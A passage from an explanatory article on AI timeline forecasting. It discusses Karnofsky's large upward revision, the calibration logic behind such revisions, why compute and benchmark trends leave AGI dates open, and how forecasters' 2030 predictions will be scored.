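In his defence, Karnofsky said he knew of very few people who had made comparably specific forecasts that now look more correct.

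Such a revision, from 10% to over 50%, is unusual for a well-calibrated forecaster, but it isn't proof of a mistake. As a rough guide, if such a forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, at most one in five of those forecasts should ever climb to 50%. If more did, and half of those events then happened, more than 10% of all the events would happen. Similar revisions by Cotra, Metaculus and others add little evidence of error, because these forecasters were largely reacting to the same news.

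The new estimate is itself only a forecast. It shows that Karnofsky thinks his old one was too late, and he may have over-corrected.

### What compute and benchmarks leave open

Cotra's forecast of spending was fairly good, but her date for transformative AI also depended on how much computation such a system would need, which nobody can yet measure. Someone could correctly predict the cost of every training run to 2040 and still be decades wrong about AGI if it needs something other than more computation. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of respondents thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

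Similarly, a forecaster who correctly predicts benchmark scores may not know when AI will acquire the particular abilities that a job requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that specific abilities can appear unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily, though researchers disagree about how unpredictably. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

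People who have seen the same results can reasonably give different dates. One commenter in the thread argued that Cotra's original date hadn't been proved wrong, because she was forecasting AI that transforms the economy. The commenter's own median for such AI was around 2045, about 14 years later than Karnofsky's.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including the one about Nick Bostrom affirming AGI. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%, while Samotsvety gave a similar milestone 31%. If AGI arrives by 2030, that will count heavily against the superforecasters. If it doesn't, the result will favor them over Samotsvety by only about 1.4 to 1, because Samotsvety also thought AGI would probably take longer.
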